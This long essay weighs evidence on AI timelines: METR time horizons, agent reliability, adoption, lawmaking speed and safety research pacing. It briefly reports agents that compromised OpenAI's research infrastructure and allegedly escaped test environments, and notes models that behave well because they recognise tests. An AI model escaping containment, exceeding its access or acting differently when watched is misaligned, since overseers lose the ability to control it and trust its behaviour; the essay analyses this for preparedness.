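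The work that AI can't do also limits how much it can speed up research. If AI made 80% of research work instantaneous and left the other 20% unchanged, research would go five times as fast. Reaching 10× would require automating 90%. Jones and Tonetti call the remaining tasks weak links. They find that automation speeds up growth in the wider economy, but that weak links make the acceleration "remarkably slow". AI research has fewer weak links than most industries, since nearly all of it happens on computers.

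Training data could become a bottleneck. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI can generate its own practice material in mathematics and coding because answers there are easier to check than to find. A model can write many problems, keep those whose answers pass a check, and train on them. People who expect a fast explosion think automated researchers will invent methods that learn other skills from only a little human data. Skeptics expect such methods to be hard to invent.

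### The argument from growth rates

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that a century of technological progress could happen in a decade. They compare the growth of human and AI research effort, without relying on any single company's data. The number of human researchers rises by a few percent a year, while the amount of thinking that AI systems can do multiplies. Once AI contributes as much as people do, total research effort grows at nearly AI's rate.

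The switch can look abrupt. Suppose human researchers contribute 100 units of effort, growing by 4% a year, and AI contributes 1 unit, growing tenfold a year. Total effort rises by 13% in the first year, 83% in the second and 434% in the third. Someone who looked only at AI's initial contribution would have thought it negligible.

But results don't necessarily grow as fast as effort. If capability follows the logarithm of effort, as in the formula C = a + b · log R, then tenfold growth in effort every year raises capability by the same amount each year. That amount would be almost 60 times the yearly gain from 4% growth, but progress would still be linear. The comparison is therefore better evidence for much faster progress than for an explosion. It also assumes that AI effort can substitute for human effort. A million systems that each do four fifths of a scientist's job would accomplish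 far less than 800,000 scientists if nobody does the remaining fifth.

The argument is also weaker for AI research than for science in general. Most sciences have relied on slowly growing numbers of people, so a sudden abundance of research labor would be a big change for them. AI developers have been multiplying their computing power every year for a long time, and the current trend in capability already reflects that growth. Adding AI labor would make research labor grow faster, while computing power, another important input, would keep growing at the same rate or more slowly.

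Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the automation company Mechanize, objects to the idea of an intelligence explosion itself. In Patel's *AGI is still 30 years away*, he compared the idea to calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion. Mechanical power increased enormously, but agriculture, transport, law, finance and cities also changed, and he expects AI to transform the economy through a similar mix of changes. His analogy is a good reason to doubt that smarter AI would quickly transform everything else, but a weaker reason to doubt rapid progress in AI software, which depends on far fewer other industries.

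### How much feedback a long forecast can absorb

If a milestone is 30 years away at today's pace, speeding up research by a factor of s for d years brings it forward by (s − 1) · d years, as long as it doesn't arrive before the speed-up ends. To shorten the wait to 10 years, AI would have to speed up progress threefold for ten years, fivefold for five years or elevenfold for two. Doubling the pace for three years would bring the milestone forward by only three years.

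The next table assumes that the speed-up starts at 1 and grows smoothly with capability. The first column shows the progress, in years at today's pace, needed to double the speed-up.

| Progress needed to double the speed-up | Wait with a ceiling of 2× | Wait with a ceiling of 4× | Wait with no ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years' worth | 15.4 years | 8.7 years | 2.9 years |
| 5 years' worth | 16.1 years | 10.4 years | 7.1 years |
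| 10 years' worth | 17.2 years | 13.3 years | 12.6 years |
| 20 years' worth | 19.4 years | 18.7 years | 18.7 years |

With a ceiling of 2× on the speed-up, a 30-year wait falls to 15 to 19 years, whether the loop is strong or weak. A lasting speed-up of the size METR measured would therefore halve the wait, but that would still leave more than a decade of a 30-year forecast and about 30 years of a 60-year one. With a higher ceiling, the strength of the loop matters much more. Even a weak loop, in which the speed-up doubles only once per decade's worth of progress, cuts the 30 years to about 13.

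Slower growth in computing power would have the opposite effect. If it cut the underlying pace of progress to a third after 2030, AI would have to speed up research threefold just to keep progress at today's rate. The shortage would also leave fewer chips for experiments, making that speed-up harder to achieve. Together, these two effects can make a coherent case for a timeline of decades, but only if the slowdown arrives before the feedback loop has produced most of its acceleration.

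New measurements could soon show which case is closer to the truth. If s is now 1.8 and keeps doubling with every 2.4 years' worth of progress, it will reach 3.6 around September 2027. If s is now 1.5 and doubles with every 3.4 years' worth of progress, it will reach 3 in the first half of 2028. If s can't exceed 2, it will hardly have changed by either date. METR's method could probably detect a further doubling, since it detected the first one with a lower bound of 1.5×, but only if Anthropic gives evaluators access again and lets them publish more of their findings.

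## Why effects in the world need not follow the capability curve

Even a correct forecast of AI capability would not be enough to predict when AI will change work, science or security. A system that improves by small, regular amounts may suddenly become able to do a job it had always failed at. Very fast improvement may also go years without changing much outside the organization that built the system. The case for having decades to prepare depends on the assumption that effects grow in step with capability, so that serious ones arrive only near advanced AI.

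### Small gains on every step

Suppose an AI agent, a system that works through a task on its own one action at a time, has to complete 100 steps, and a single failure ruins the result. If it gets each step right independently with probability p, it completes n steps with probability p^n.

| Reliability per step | Success on 10 steps | On 100 steps | On 1,000 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
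|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 74% | 5% | Almost 0 | 23 |
| 98% | 82% | 13% | Almost 0 | 34 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 |

If an agent's reliability on single steps rose from 97% to 99%, its success rate on a 100-step task would rise from 5% to 37%. Another 0.9 points of single-step reliability would raise that success rate to 90%. Someone who tested only single steps would see the rise from 97% to 99% and call progress slow.

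The last column is a time horizon counted in steps. It is roughly 0.69 divided by the failure rate, so an agent whose failure rate halves every year doubles its horizon every year. If the failure rate falls by equal amounts, from 3% to 2% to 1%, the horizon grows faster than exponentially and becomes infinite when the failure rate reaches zero. So a person can believe that AI improves by equal amounts and still expect abrupt changes in which tasks it can finish.

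Real agents can also correct themselves. If an agent that is 97% reliable at each step notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, only 0.3% of its steps do lasting damage, and its success on the 100-step task rises from 5% to 74% without any improvement in its per-step reliability. This only helps where mistakes can be undone. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites METR's acknowledgment that very few of its tasks punish a single mistake, whereas an agent at work might delete a customer's data or pay the wrong supplier.

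Employers may also set their own reliability thresholds. A company that will give an agent a 100-step job only if it succeeds 95% of the time needs an agent with 99.95% reliability per step. At 99% per step, the agent would fail almost two thirds of the jobs, and the company would probably leave the work to its staff. Its use of AI could stay near zero through years of steady improvement and then rise quickly.

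### Ord's half-life model

Toby Ord applied similar reasoning to METR's results in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He proposed that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for every minute that a person would need for the task, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. Then

chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the agent's 50% time horizon, which acts as a half-life. Doubling the length squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks succeeds at a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord observed that people's success falls more slowly than this as tasks get longer, perhaps because people are better at recovering from mistakes.

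The formula converts a horizon at one success rate into a horizon at any other. An agent with a half-life of 27 hours would have a horizon of 8.7 hours at 80% success, 4.1 hours at 90% and 23 minutes at 99%. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus complains that a chart of 50% success does not address reliability, which he considers the central weakness of generative AI. If Ord is right, reliability can be calculated from the chart, but reliable work comes much later than work at 50% success. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would take 22 months to grow from 23 minutes to 27 hours.

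METR's measurements fit Ord's model only roughly. Under the model, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6 it was a tenth (70 minutes against 12 hours), and for Mythos Preview about a fifth (3 hours against 16). These agents fail more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than the model predicts. Perhaps the risk of failure drops once an agent has understood a task and started well.

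The logistic curve could also cause much of the mismatch. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), reasonable alternatives lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both corrections applied in full to Opus 4.6, its 50% and 80% horizons would be 7.8 and 2.3 hours, a ratio close to Ord's. The true figures probably lie between these and the original estimates.

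Current tests cannot measure much higher success rates. If 2% of the tasks had faulty instructions or scoring, a perfect agent would score 98% and appear to have no 99% horizon. The tests therefore provide the least evidence about performance at the level of reliability a bank or hospital would demand.

### Abilities at particular levels of loss

A similar pattern appears in pretraining loss. OpenAI lists what its base models could do, or could soon be trained to do, as their log-perplexity fell.

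| Log-perplexity | Model | New ability |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Productive step-by-step reasoning, which led to reasoning models |
| About 0.76 | A 2026 model | A run of groundbreaking results in mathematics |

OpenAI had been testing its models on open problems in mathematics for more than a year when it moved to a model with a loss of 0.76. Solutions then began to appear one after another in a single internal chat thread, including some to questions its staff had thought about for years. At some loss below 0.8, its models also gained cybersecurity abilities that OpenAI calls transformative. OpenAI says nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which loss.

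A small drop in loss might matter so much partly because loss is an average per token, so improvements accumulate over a long text. Loss fell by 0.15 between GPT-4 and the model at 0.76. Over 100 typical tokens, the model at 0.76 therefore assigns the actual text e^15, or about three million, times the probability that GPT-4 does. It isn't three million times as likely to find a proof, because a proof can be worded in many ways, but small gains per token still compound much as small gains per step do.

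The correlation between models' loss and their abilities doesn't show that lower loss caused the abilities. Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point about the mathematical results and asks how much of the correlation exists because everything about the models keeps improving. OpenAI also concedes that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. The model that solved the problems had both a lower loss and newer training on top, and the published figures don't separate their effects.

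Models from other companies could help test whether loss largely determines which abilities are within a model's reach. Microsoft measured its MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's test text, with the same tokenizer, and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If the idea is right, the two should end up with similar abilities after similar further training. A Microsoft model at 0.76 that solved no open problems, despite good reasoning training, would count against the idea.

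Some of the suddenness also comes from counting only complete proofs as results. A model that gets 90% of the way through each of a hundred proofs has solved none of them, and a slightly better model may solve a dozen. The underlying skill could have grown smoothly, but mathematicians would have had as little warning as if it had jumped.

### Success on OpenAI's own research tasks

Fast gains on tests can also have modest effects at work. Lee notes that workplace tasks are often tied to other tasks and other people, and that their goals may change midway. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on how its researchers use coding agents, has the most detailed public data on such work. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 23% without human help in March and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

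Agents' success rates varied widely with the kind of work. Between August and October, they succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. It adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

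These rates leave out successes that needed a person's help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report in the same series, found in September that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months. The same report announced that OpenAI had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both can be true because a researcher can steer an agent through days of work that it would rarely finish alone.

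The rise since March may not reflect capability alone. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. The figures understate the improvement if researchers now assign harder tasks, and overstate it if they have learned which requests to avoid.

### Naam's horizons of a few minutes

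OpenAI's data are also the basis for the sharpest criticism of METR's chart. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compares 80% horizons of 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with estimates from ECI scores, which were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. The forecast in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, was too high by a factor of more than 100.

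Naam's comparison depends on whose time counts as the length of a task. METR's times come from skilled people who don't know the particular codebase or project, and Naam acknowledges that a specialist may be up to ten times as fast. OpenAI's task lengths are estimates of how long a person would need. If that person is one of OpenAI's own researchers, a 16-minute task could count as a 160-minute task by METR's standard. That would reduce the gap at OpenAI from a factor of 33 to about 3.

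The benchmark side of the comparison is uncertain too. A factor of 33 over 16 minutes implies an 80% horizon of almost nine hours, but that figure is converted from ECI rather than measured by METR. A similar conversion overstated the horizon of Mythos Preview almost twofold. An error of that size here would reduce the remaining gap to a factor of about 2. Even METR's direct measurements rely on estimated human times for most of the long tasks.

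Task success at OpenAI is also hard to judge. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded and left out those with uncertain outcomes. If the classifier was too lenient, or if most of the uncertain cases were failures, the true horizon would be shorter than Naam's estimate.

Impossible requests shorten an agent's measured 80% horizon far more than one might expect. Suppose no agent could complete 15% of the requests, because the instructions are unclear or a tool is broken. An agent must then complete 94% of the remaining requests to reach 80% overall. Under Ord's model, this cuts its measured 80% horizon to just over a quarter of its length. If 20% of requests were impossible, the horizon would fall to zero, however capable the agent. Naam was right to adjust for impossible requests, but small errors in the adjustment produce large errors in the estimated horizon.

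The choice of success rate also affects how fast real-world horizons seem to grow. The next table shows the horizons we get by fitting the kind of curve METR uses to OpenAI's two published rates for each month.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

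The 80% figures are sensitive to small changes in the data because they lie far outside its range. If the October rate for the longer tasks were 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes instead of 16. But the table shows how Naam can find slow growth in the same data where others see success rates doubling. Agents got much better at long tasks, which flattened the curve, so the gains look small when extended to short tasks. The flatter curve suggests that length now matters less than other difficulties, such as the kind of work and how clearly the researcher described it.

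The 50% horizon at OpenAI is about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. If it doubled every five months, it would reach 27 hours in a year and a half. The gap is therefore a good reason not to read METR's chart as a list of jobs that AI can take over today, but it is only weak support for decades of delay. The argument for decades would need the 80% horizon to keep growing slowly. At one doubling every 19 months, that horizon would take about 15 years to grow from 16 minutes to a working month.

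### Work that needs judgment

Developers train models most easily where a program can check the answer, so Kinniment and colleagues included work that requires judgment. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

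Designs could improve a lot and still score zero, because "useful to a METR researcher" is a threshold, like completing a 100-step task. The philosophical task is more informative about gradual improvement because models can do it somewhat better or worse. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long been skeptical of benchmarks, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

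Agents at OpenAI have similar weaknesses. TechRadar reports that they still struggle with research judgment, experiment planning and software quality, and often need close supervision. It can also take time to confirm success in such work, for example whether a new research direction was a good choice. Newsroom America notes that this makes reinforcement learning harder to apply.

An employer who has to find and fix a hidden flaw in an agent's work may save little time, especially if finding the flaw takes as long as doing the work. An AI judge might overlook the same flaws or favor work by other AI systems, which is a reason to be wary of success rates based on its judgments.

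At OpenAI, people still choose the research priorities and decide which results to pursue. High-level planning made up very little of what agents wrote there between January and August. If AI judgment about what to research improves slowly, it will delay the automation of whole jobs even while coding and mathematics improve quickly, though the delay could be short if better base models also bring better judgment. A few results from a single month aren't enough to tell which is more likely.

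### "AI as Normal Technology"

The best-known argument that AI's effects will be slow doesn't assume that capability grows slowly or linearly. In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. Their account, as Second Thoughts describes it, has four stages: researchers invent a method, companies build products on it, people and firms choose to use them, and organizations then change their procedures, structures and rules to fit. Each stage takes time, and the last takes the longest.

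Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the later stages feed back into the earlier ones. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero needed only three hours of training to surpass every human chess player, because it could learn by playing against itself. Waymo's self-driving cars have taken about twenty years to develop, because engineers have to test each improvement on real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most valuable work to resemble driving, because much of the knowledge it requires is secret or was never written down, and an AI system can only acquire it on the job.

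Concern about safety slows the process further. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. After failures like that, regulators and hospitals have good reason to insist on long trials. Narayanan and Kapoor think the same caution should apply wherever mistakes could do serious harm, so their forecast of slow change is partly a recommendation.

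Their adoption figures show how misleading a count of users can be. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it rarely, so its use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Assuming AI made those hours about 25% more productive, it raised labor productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. At that rate, even if people used AI for half of all working hours, total productivity would rise by only about 12.5%. A larger effect would require agents that take over whole tasks.

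Adoption could take years or decades, depending on its growth rate, regardless of how capability changes. The table starts from the August 2024 range and shows when AI would be used in half of all working hours.

| Share of working hours in August 2024 | Share doubles every year | Every 2 years | Every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 2028 | 2032 | 2043 |
| 0.5% | 2031 | 2037 | 2057 |

These dates are somewhat early because adoption usually slows before it reaches everyone. From the same starting point, a person can expect the change within a few years or not before the 2050s, depending on which column they use. Benchmarks provide almost no evidence about which column is right.

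On capability itself, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI can far surpass people at most real tasks, because chance plays too large a part in them. They predict, for example, that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, there would be less to gain from rushing to adopt AI.

### The reply, and adoption so far

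The AI Futures Project replied that AI is already spreading faster than earlier technologies, citing a survey in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. A reader pointed out that the survey covered only doctors who already used language models, so it doesn't measure use among all doctors. The reply's stronger point is that people can adopt AI without waiting for their institutions. For example, a doctor can consult a chatbot between patients without the hospital having to approve a device.

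Another reader replied that the larger forecasts depend on AI agents controlling real processes, not on this kind of use. Some people, the reader wrote, still have to sign documents in pen and fax them four decades after their employers adopted email. Both readers are describing real diffusion, since private use can spread in months while a procedure that depends on several organizations may take decades to change.

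The AI Futures Project also disputed the comparison with self-driving cars. A teenager learns to drive in hours, so slow learning may be a weakness of current AI rather than a feature of the task. AI that learned as efficiently as people would need far less experience on real roads. One reader suspected that evolved skills in balance and movement, which an AI system would lack, contribute as much to people's speed as efficient learning does. Nobody will know until someone builds a system that learns that quickly, and regulators might still want years of safety records for it.

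OpenAI's researchers adopted coding agents extremely fast. At the start of 2026, the typical researcher made only modest use of them. By mid-August, the research organization was getting 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. In October, the median researcher's daily use was worth $2,400 at list prices, 62% more than in September. In a hypothetical survey that EconoTimes describes, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's staff to keep the best agents.

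OpenAI is about the easiest place for AI to spread, because its staff build the tools, do nearly all their work on computers and need no regulator's permission to change how they work. Few other employers could justify the cost, since $2,400 a day comes to about $600,000 over a working year. OpenAI's experience is therefore a guide to the fastest adoption one could expect. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!, May 2026) argues that American companies in general still hesitate to hand over control. It remains plausible that AI will take decades to spread through the economy as a whole, but slow adoption is no longer a good reason to expect a delay in AI research.

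### Effects that don't wait for adoption

Slow diffusion delays the effects that pass through hospitals, courts and ordinary firms, but it gives much less protection against an AI system that causes damage before anyone has bought it. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and temporarily shut down the service it used for training. In August, it found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have reached the critical level for cyber capabilities defined in the company's safety policy. In November, California sued the company, alleging that agents had escaped from test environments in at least 80 incidents.

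Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that intelligence isn't the same as power, and that people decide how much power an AI system gets. They recommend limiting each system to the access it needs, monitoring it and building in circuit breakers. They also expect companies to want control because unreliable agents are bad for business. OpenAI's conduct partly supports this. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and introduced stricter controls, though only after the agents had got through the old ones.

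Their forecast also assumes that people will keep supervising AI closely even when it slows the work. At 3.1 days of agent work for each day of human work, an OpenAI researcher who did nothing but review would have about two and a half hours to check every eight hours of agent work.

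## What institutions and safety research could do with the time

Extra years before advanced AI are valuable only if people use them to pass workable laws, repair weak defenses and solve open problems in AI safety. Of these, lawmaking is the easiest to time, because every stage has a date.

### How long a law takes

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The draft had no rules for general-purpose models, the kind that would soon power ChatGPT, so lawmakers had to add them later. The Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The first of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but lawmakers have postponed them to December 2027, more than six and a half years after the proposal. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, they now start in August 2028, more than seven years after the proposal.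 In April 2021, the best model that METR has since measured was GPT-3, with a time horizon of under a minute. The horizon has now reached 27 hours, and the high-risk duties are still a year away.

Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, a US discussion draft for regulating the most advanced models, would take 18 months to start. Over those 18 months, the time horizon will rise from 27 hours to about 50 if it grows by 1.3 hours a month, or to about 860 if it doubles every 3.6 months.

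If a government proposed a law this month and moved at the EU's pace, the law's main duties would begin in the summer of 2033. That is two years before models reach a horizon of one working month on the linear trend in hours, but almost five years after they reach one working year on the exponential trend. Even if Congress passed the American draft immediately, it would take effect only a few months before models reach the one-year horizon on the exponential trend.

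In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares politics to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. He contrasts this slow pace with the four years in which AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

But the same institutions can act within a year when a change is narrow. The Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties in November 2025, and the change became law about eight months later. The duties were postponed because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply weren't ready, even though more than four years had passed since the original proposal.

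Companies can act faster than legislatures. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes Amodei's proposal that AI companies set shared safety standards while lawmakers catch up, with outside evaluators working permanently inside each company to check compliance. He concedes that some of the most useful coordination would be legally difficult without government support, so that part would have to wait.

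A government that expects long timelines should also count back from an early date rather than the median. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, for example, had a median of 2050 but saw a substantial chance of 2039 or earlier. A legislature would have to start by 2032 to have a law like the EU's in force by 2039.

### Formal verification

Some safety research is limited by how many people work on it, and some by how long its experiments take. Other work can't start until researchers have access to the systems they want to study. A longer timeline helps each kind to a different degree, and better AI can change how much time the work needs.

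Formal verification is a good example. It proves mathematically that a program has a stated property on every input the proof covers, while ordinary testing tries only some inputs. In 2009, researchers completed a proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel (the core software that controls a computer's hardware). According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the work took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. That is about 435 lines of code per person per year. Anyone who extrapolated from this rate would have concluded that most software would never be verified.

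Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that Anthropic expected a computer-checked proof of the theorem to take several years, but that one of its internal models finished it in 11 days with only occasional high-level guidance from people. The proof has 13 million lines, though part of it came from earlier failed attempts.

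We can't calculate a speed-up by comparing seL4 with the 123 libraries, because the seL4 team proved that the kernel does everything its specification requires, while Claude's proofs are narrower. They show, for instance, that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Even so, work that used to take years of expert effort has become practical for many ordinary projects.

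The speed-up depends on the proof checker, a small program that accepts only valid proofs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it hardly matters if an AI model makes things up while writing a proof, since the checker will reject an invalid proof and the model can try again. People still have to make sure they are proving the property they care about, but they don't have to read millions of lines of proof.

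This complicates the idea that slow AI progress helps safety researchers by giving them more time, because they would get less done each year. If AI had stalled in 2009, people would have had many more years for verification, but they would still be writing the proofs by hand.

### Whether alignment research can keep up

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. It has no equivalent of a proof checker, because nobody knows how to write those goals as a mathematical statement. A model may also behave well in tests because it recognizes them as tests. Human researchers therefore have to judge whether a proposed alignment method works, and AI systems are still weak at judgment.

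OpenAI hopes that AI will help with alignment research. By March 2028, it aims to have an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision on both deep learning and alignment. Some people think AI systems could find new ways to align other AI systems, while many safety experts doubt that progress on alignment would speed up as much as progress on other abilities (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI admits that it doesn't yet know how to safely reach fully automated, aligned AI research.

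In OpenAI's post on pretraining loss, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki expects AI to contribute significantly to alignment and monitoring, but probably not fast enough to let pretraining accelerate as much as AI could make possible. He also expects the main methods of checking a model's alignment to keep getting less reliable as loss falls, and models to get better at detecting tests. If he is right, safety researchers will have to replace existing methods as well as develop new ones.

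A calculation shows how much depends on his claim. Suppose a dangerous milestone is 10 years away at today's pace. Preparing takes six years of research, which AI can speed up, and then two years of field trials, which it can't.

| Speed of AI progress | Speed of safety research | Milestone arrives after | Preparation finishes after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of today's | Half of today's | 20 years | 14 years | 6 years early |
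| Today's | Today's | 10 years | 8 years | 2 years early |
| 2× | 2× | 5 years | 5 years | Just in time |
| 4× | 4× | 2.5 years | 3.5 years | 1 year late |
| 4× | 2× | 2.5 years | 5 years | 2.5 years late |

Pachocki's expectation corresponds to the last row. The row above it also ends badly, even though AI speeds up safety research as much as everything else, because the trials still take two years. The first row is the best case for a long timeline, since progress at half speed leaves more time to spare even if safety research slows down just as much.

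Access to capable models can be an even tighter limit. Amodei calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong. But some problems may appear only in more capable systems, which researchers can't study until someone builds them. If the time horizon grew by 1.3 hours a month, researchers would have 64 years between the first model with a horizon of half a working year and the first with a horizon of a full one. If it doubles every 3.6 months, they get only 3.6 months, no matter how long the first of those models takes to arrive. Steady progress in hours would therefore help safety research greatly, and far more than steady progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, because the horizon keeps doubling as the index rises.

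Pachocki proposes tying AI development to safety results instead of dates. Companies would agree not to go beyond a set level of pretraining loss, or of some other shared measure, until they had reached a concrete safety milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. Slow safety research would then delay AI development automatically, and nobody would need to forecast how long either will take. But companies would have to agree on the measure and the milestone, and a company could still gain abilities that pretraining loss doesn't capture.

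### Safety staffing at OpenAI

A company can expand its safety research quickly when it wants to. At OpenAI, the working weeks that researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. The increase came from new hires and from researchers who moved from other work.

As a rough estimate from Greenblatt's formula for AI research, 77% more work would make safety research about 37% faster if it responds to labor in the same way and the computing power for its experiments stays fixed. That is well short of the twofold acceleration METR found in Anthropic's models. More computing power for experiments, or AI agents that do some of the work, would speed it up further, but people who have just changed fields may take months to become productive.

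Hours of work are also a poor measure of how well a company is prepared. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a dispute over whether OpenAI still has the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded it in July, while the company insists that the team remains. Pachocki doesn't sound reassured by the company's efforts. In September he wrote in an essay for OpenAI that he was concerned nobody was prepared for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence. He said the company would hold back further scaling on its own where needed, but that broader measures were required.

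### What six weeks bought at Anthropic

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if safety progress fell short. He called the six-week delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

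According to Lifland, a six-week delay to Anthropic's big pretraining run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the AI Futures Project's model, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. During the delay, Anthropic's researchers can still improve algorithms, run smaller experiments and get more out of existing models. When the training run starts, it will benefit from six more weeks of discoveries, which makes up for most of the lost time.

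Anthropic may still get much more than three days of safety work out of the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, including some of its senior technical leaders. A hundred people working for six weeks put in about 12 person-years. The company has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters that make its most sensitive models harder to steal. Not all of this depended on the delay, since some of the work had begun earlier and Anthropic could have moved the staff without postponing anything.

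The same six weeks can be measured in at least three ways: as 42 days on the calendar, as a delay of two or three days to dangerous capabilities, and as perhaps a dozen person-years of extra safety work. The last two matter most for preparation, and either can change without the other. A company that paused all AI research but assigned nobody to safety would gain a lot of calendar time but make little use of it.

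Amodei also proposes a waiting period before a company may use a new and significantly better model to help develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait, and he suggests that the law require 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project estimated what such rules would do if companies followed them throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
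|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, got similar results from the same model for the later milestone of superintelligence. A 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delays it by 126. The delay is longer than the wait because the wait applies to one new model after another. Research never stops, though, because the company keeps using the last model that has completed its wait, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

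Amodei has written that an extra year or two, if spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. His 60-day rule would provide about four months. All of these estimates come from a single model in which progress becomes very fast once AI automates AI research, so they would change if that feedback were weaker. They suggest that pausing one activity gains little time while everything around it continues.

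### Room for trial and correction

The best argument for slow progress is that it gives people time to correct mistakes before a more capable system arrives. Hospitals can withdraw a diagnostic tool that misses too many cases, and regulators can rewrite a rule that proves unworkable. When new models arrive every few months, they may still be investigating one failure when the next occurs.

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, has proposed using what she calls adaptation buffers. The first model with a dangerous new ability is usually expensive, and only a few companies can build anything like it. Costs then fall and others catch up, until almost anyone can get the ability. The buffer is the time in between, when society knows what is coming and can strengthen its defenses.

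The length of a buffer depends on the pace of progress. Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. At 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, that is a lead of 7 to 14 points. If everyone's pace doubled while the lead in points stayed the same, the buffer would shrink to between three and six months. If progress slowed, the buffer would grow, regardless of how far away advanced AI was.

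Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos Preview model was a real-world test of how well people use a buffer. When Anthropic found that the model was exceptionally good at discovering security flaws, it withheld the model from the public and gave about 50 partners access so that they could fix their software first. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that after a month the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In a separate scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, the model flagged 6,202 problems as serious. Independent security firms checked 1,752 of its findings and confirmed about 91%.

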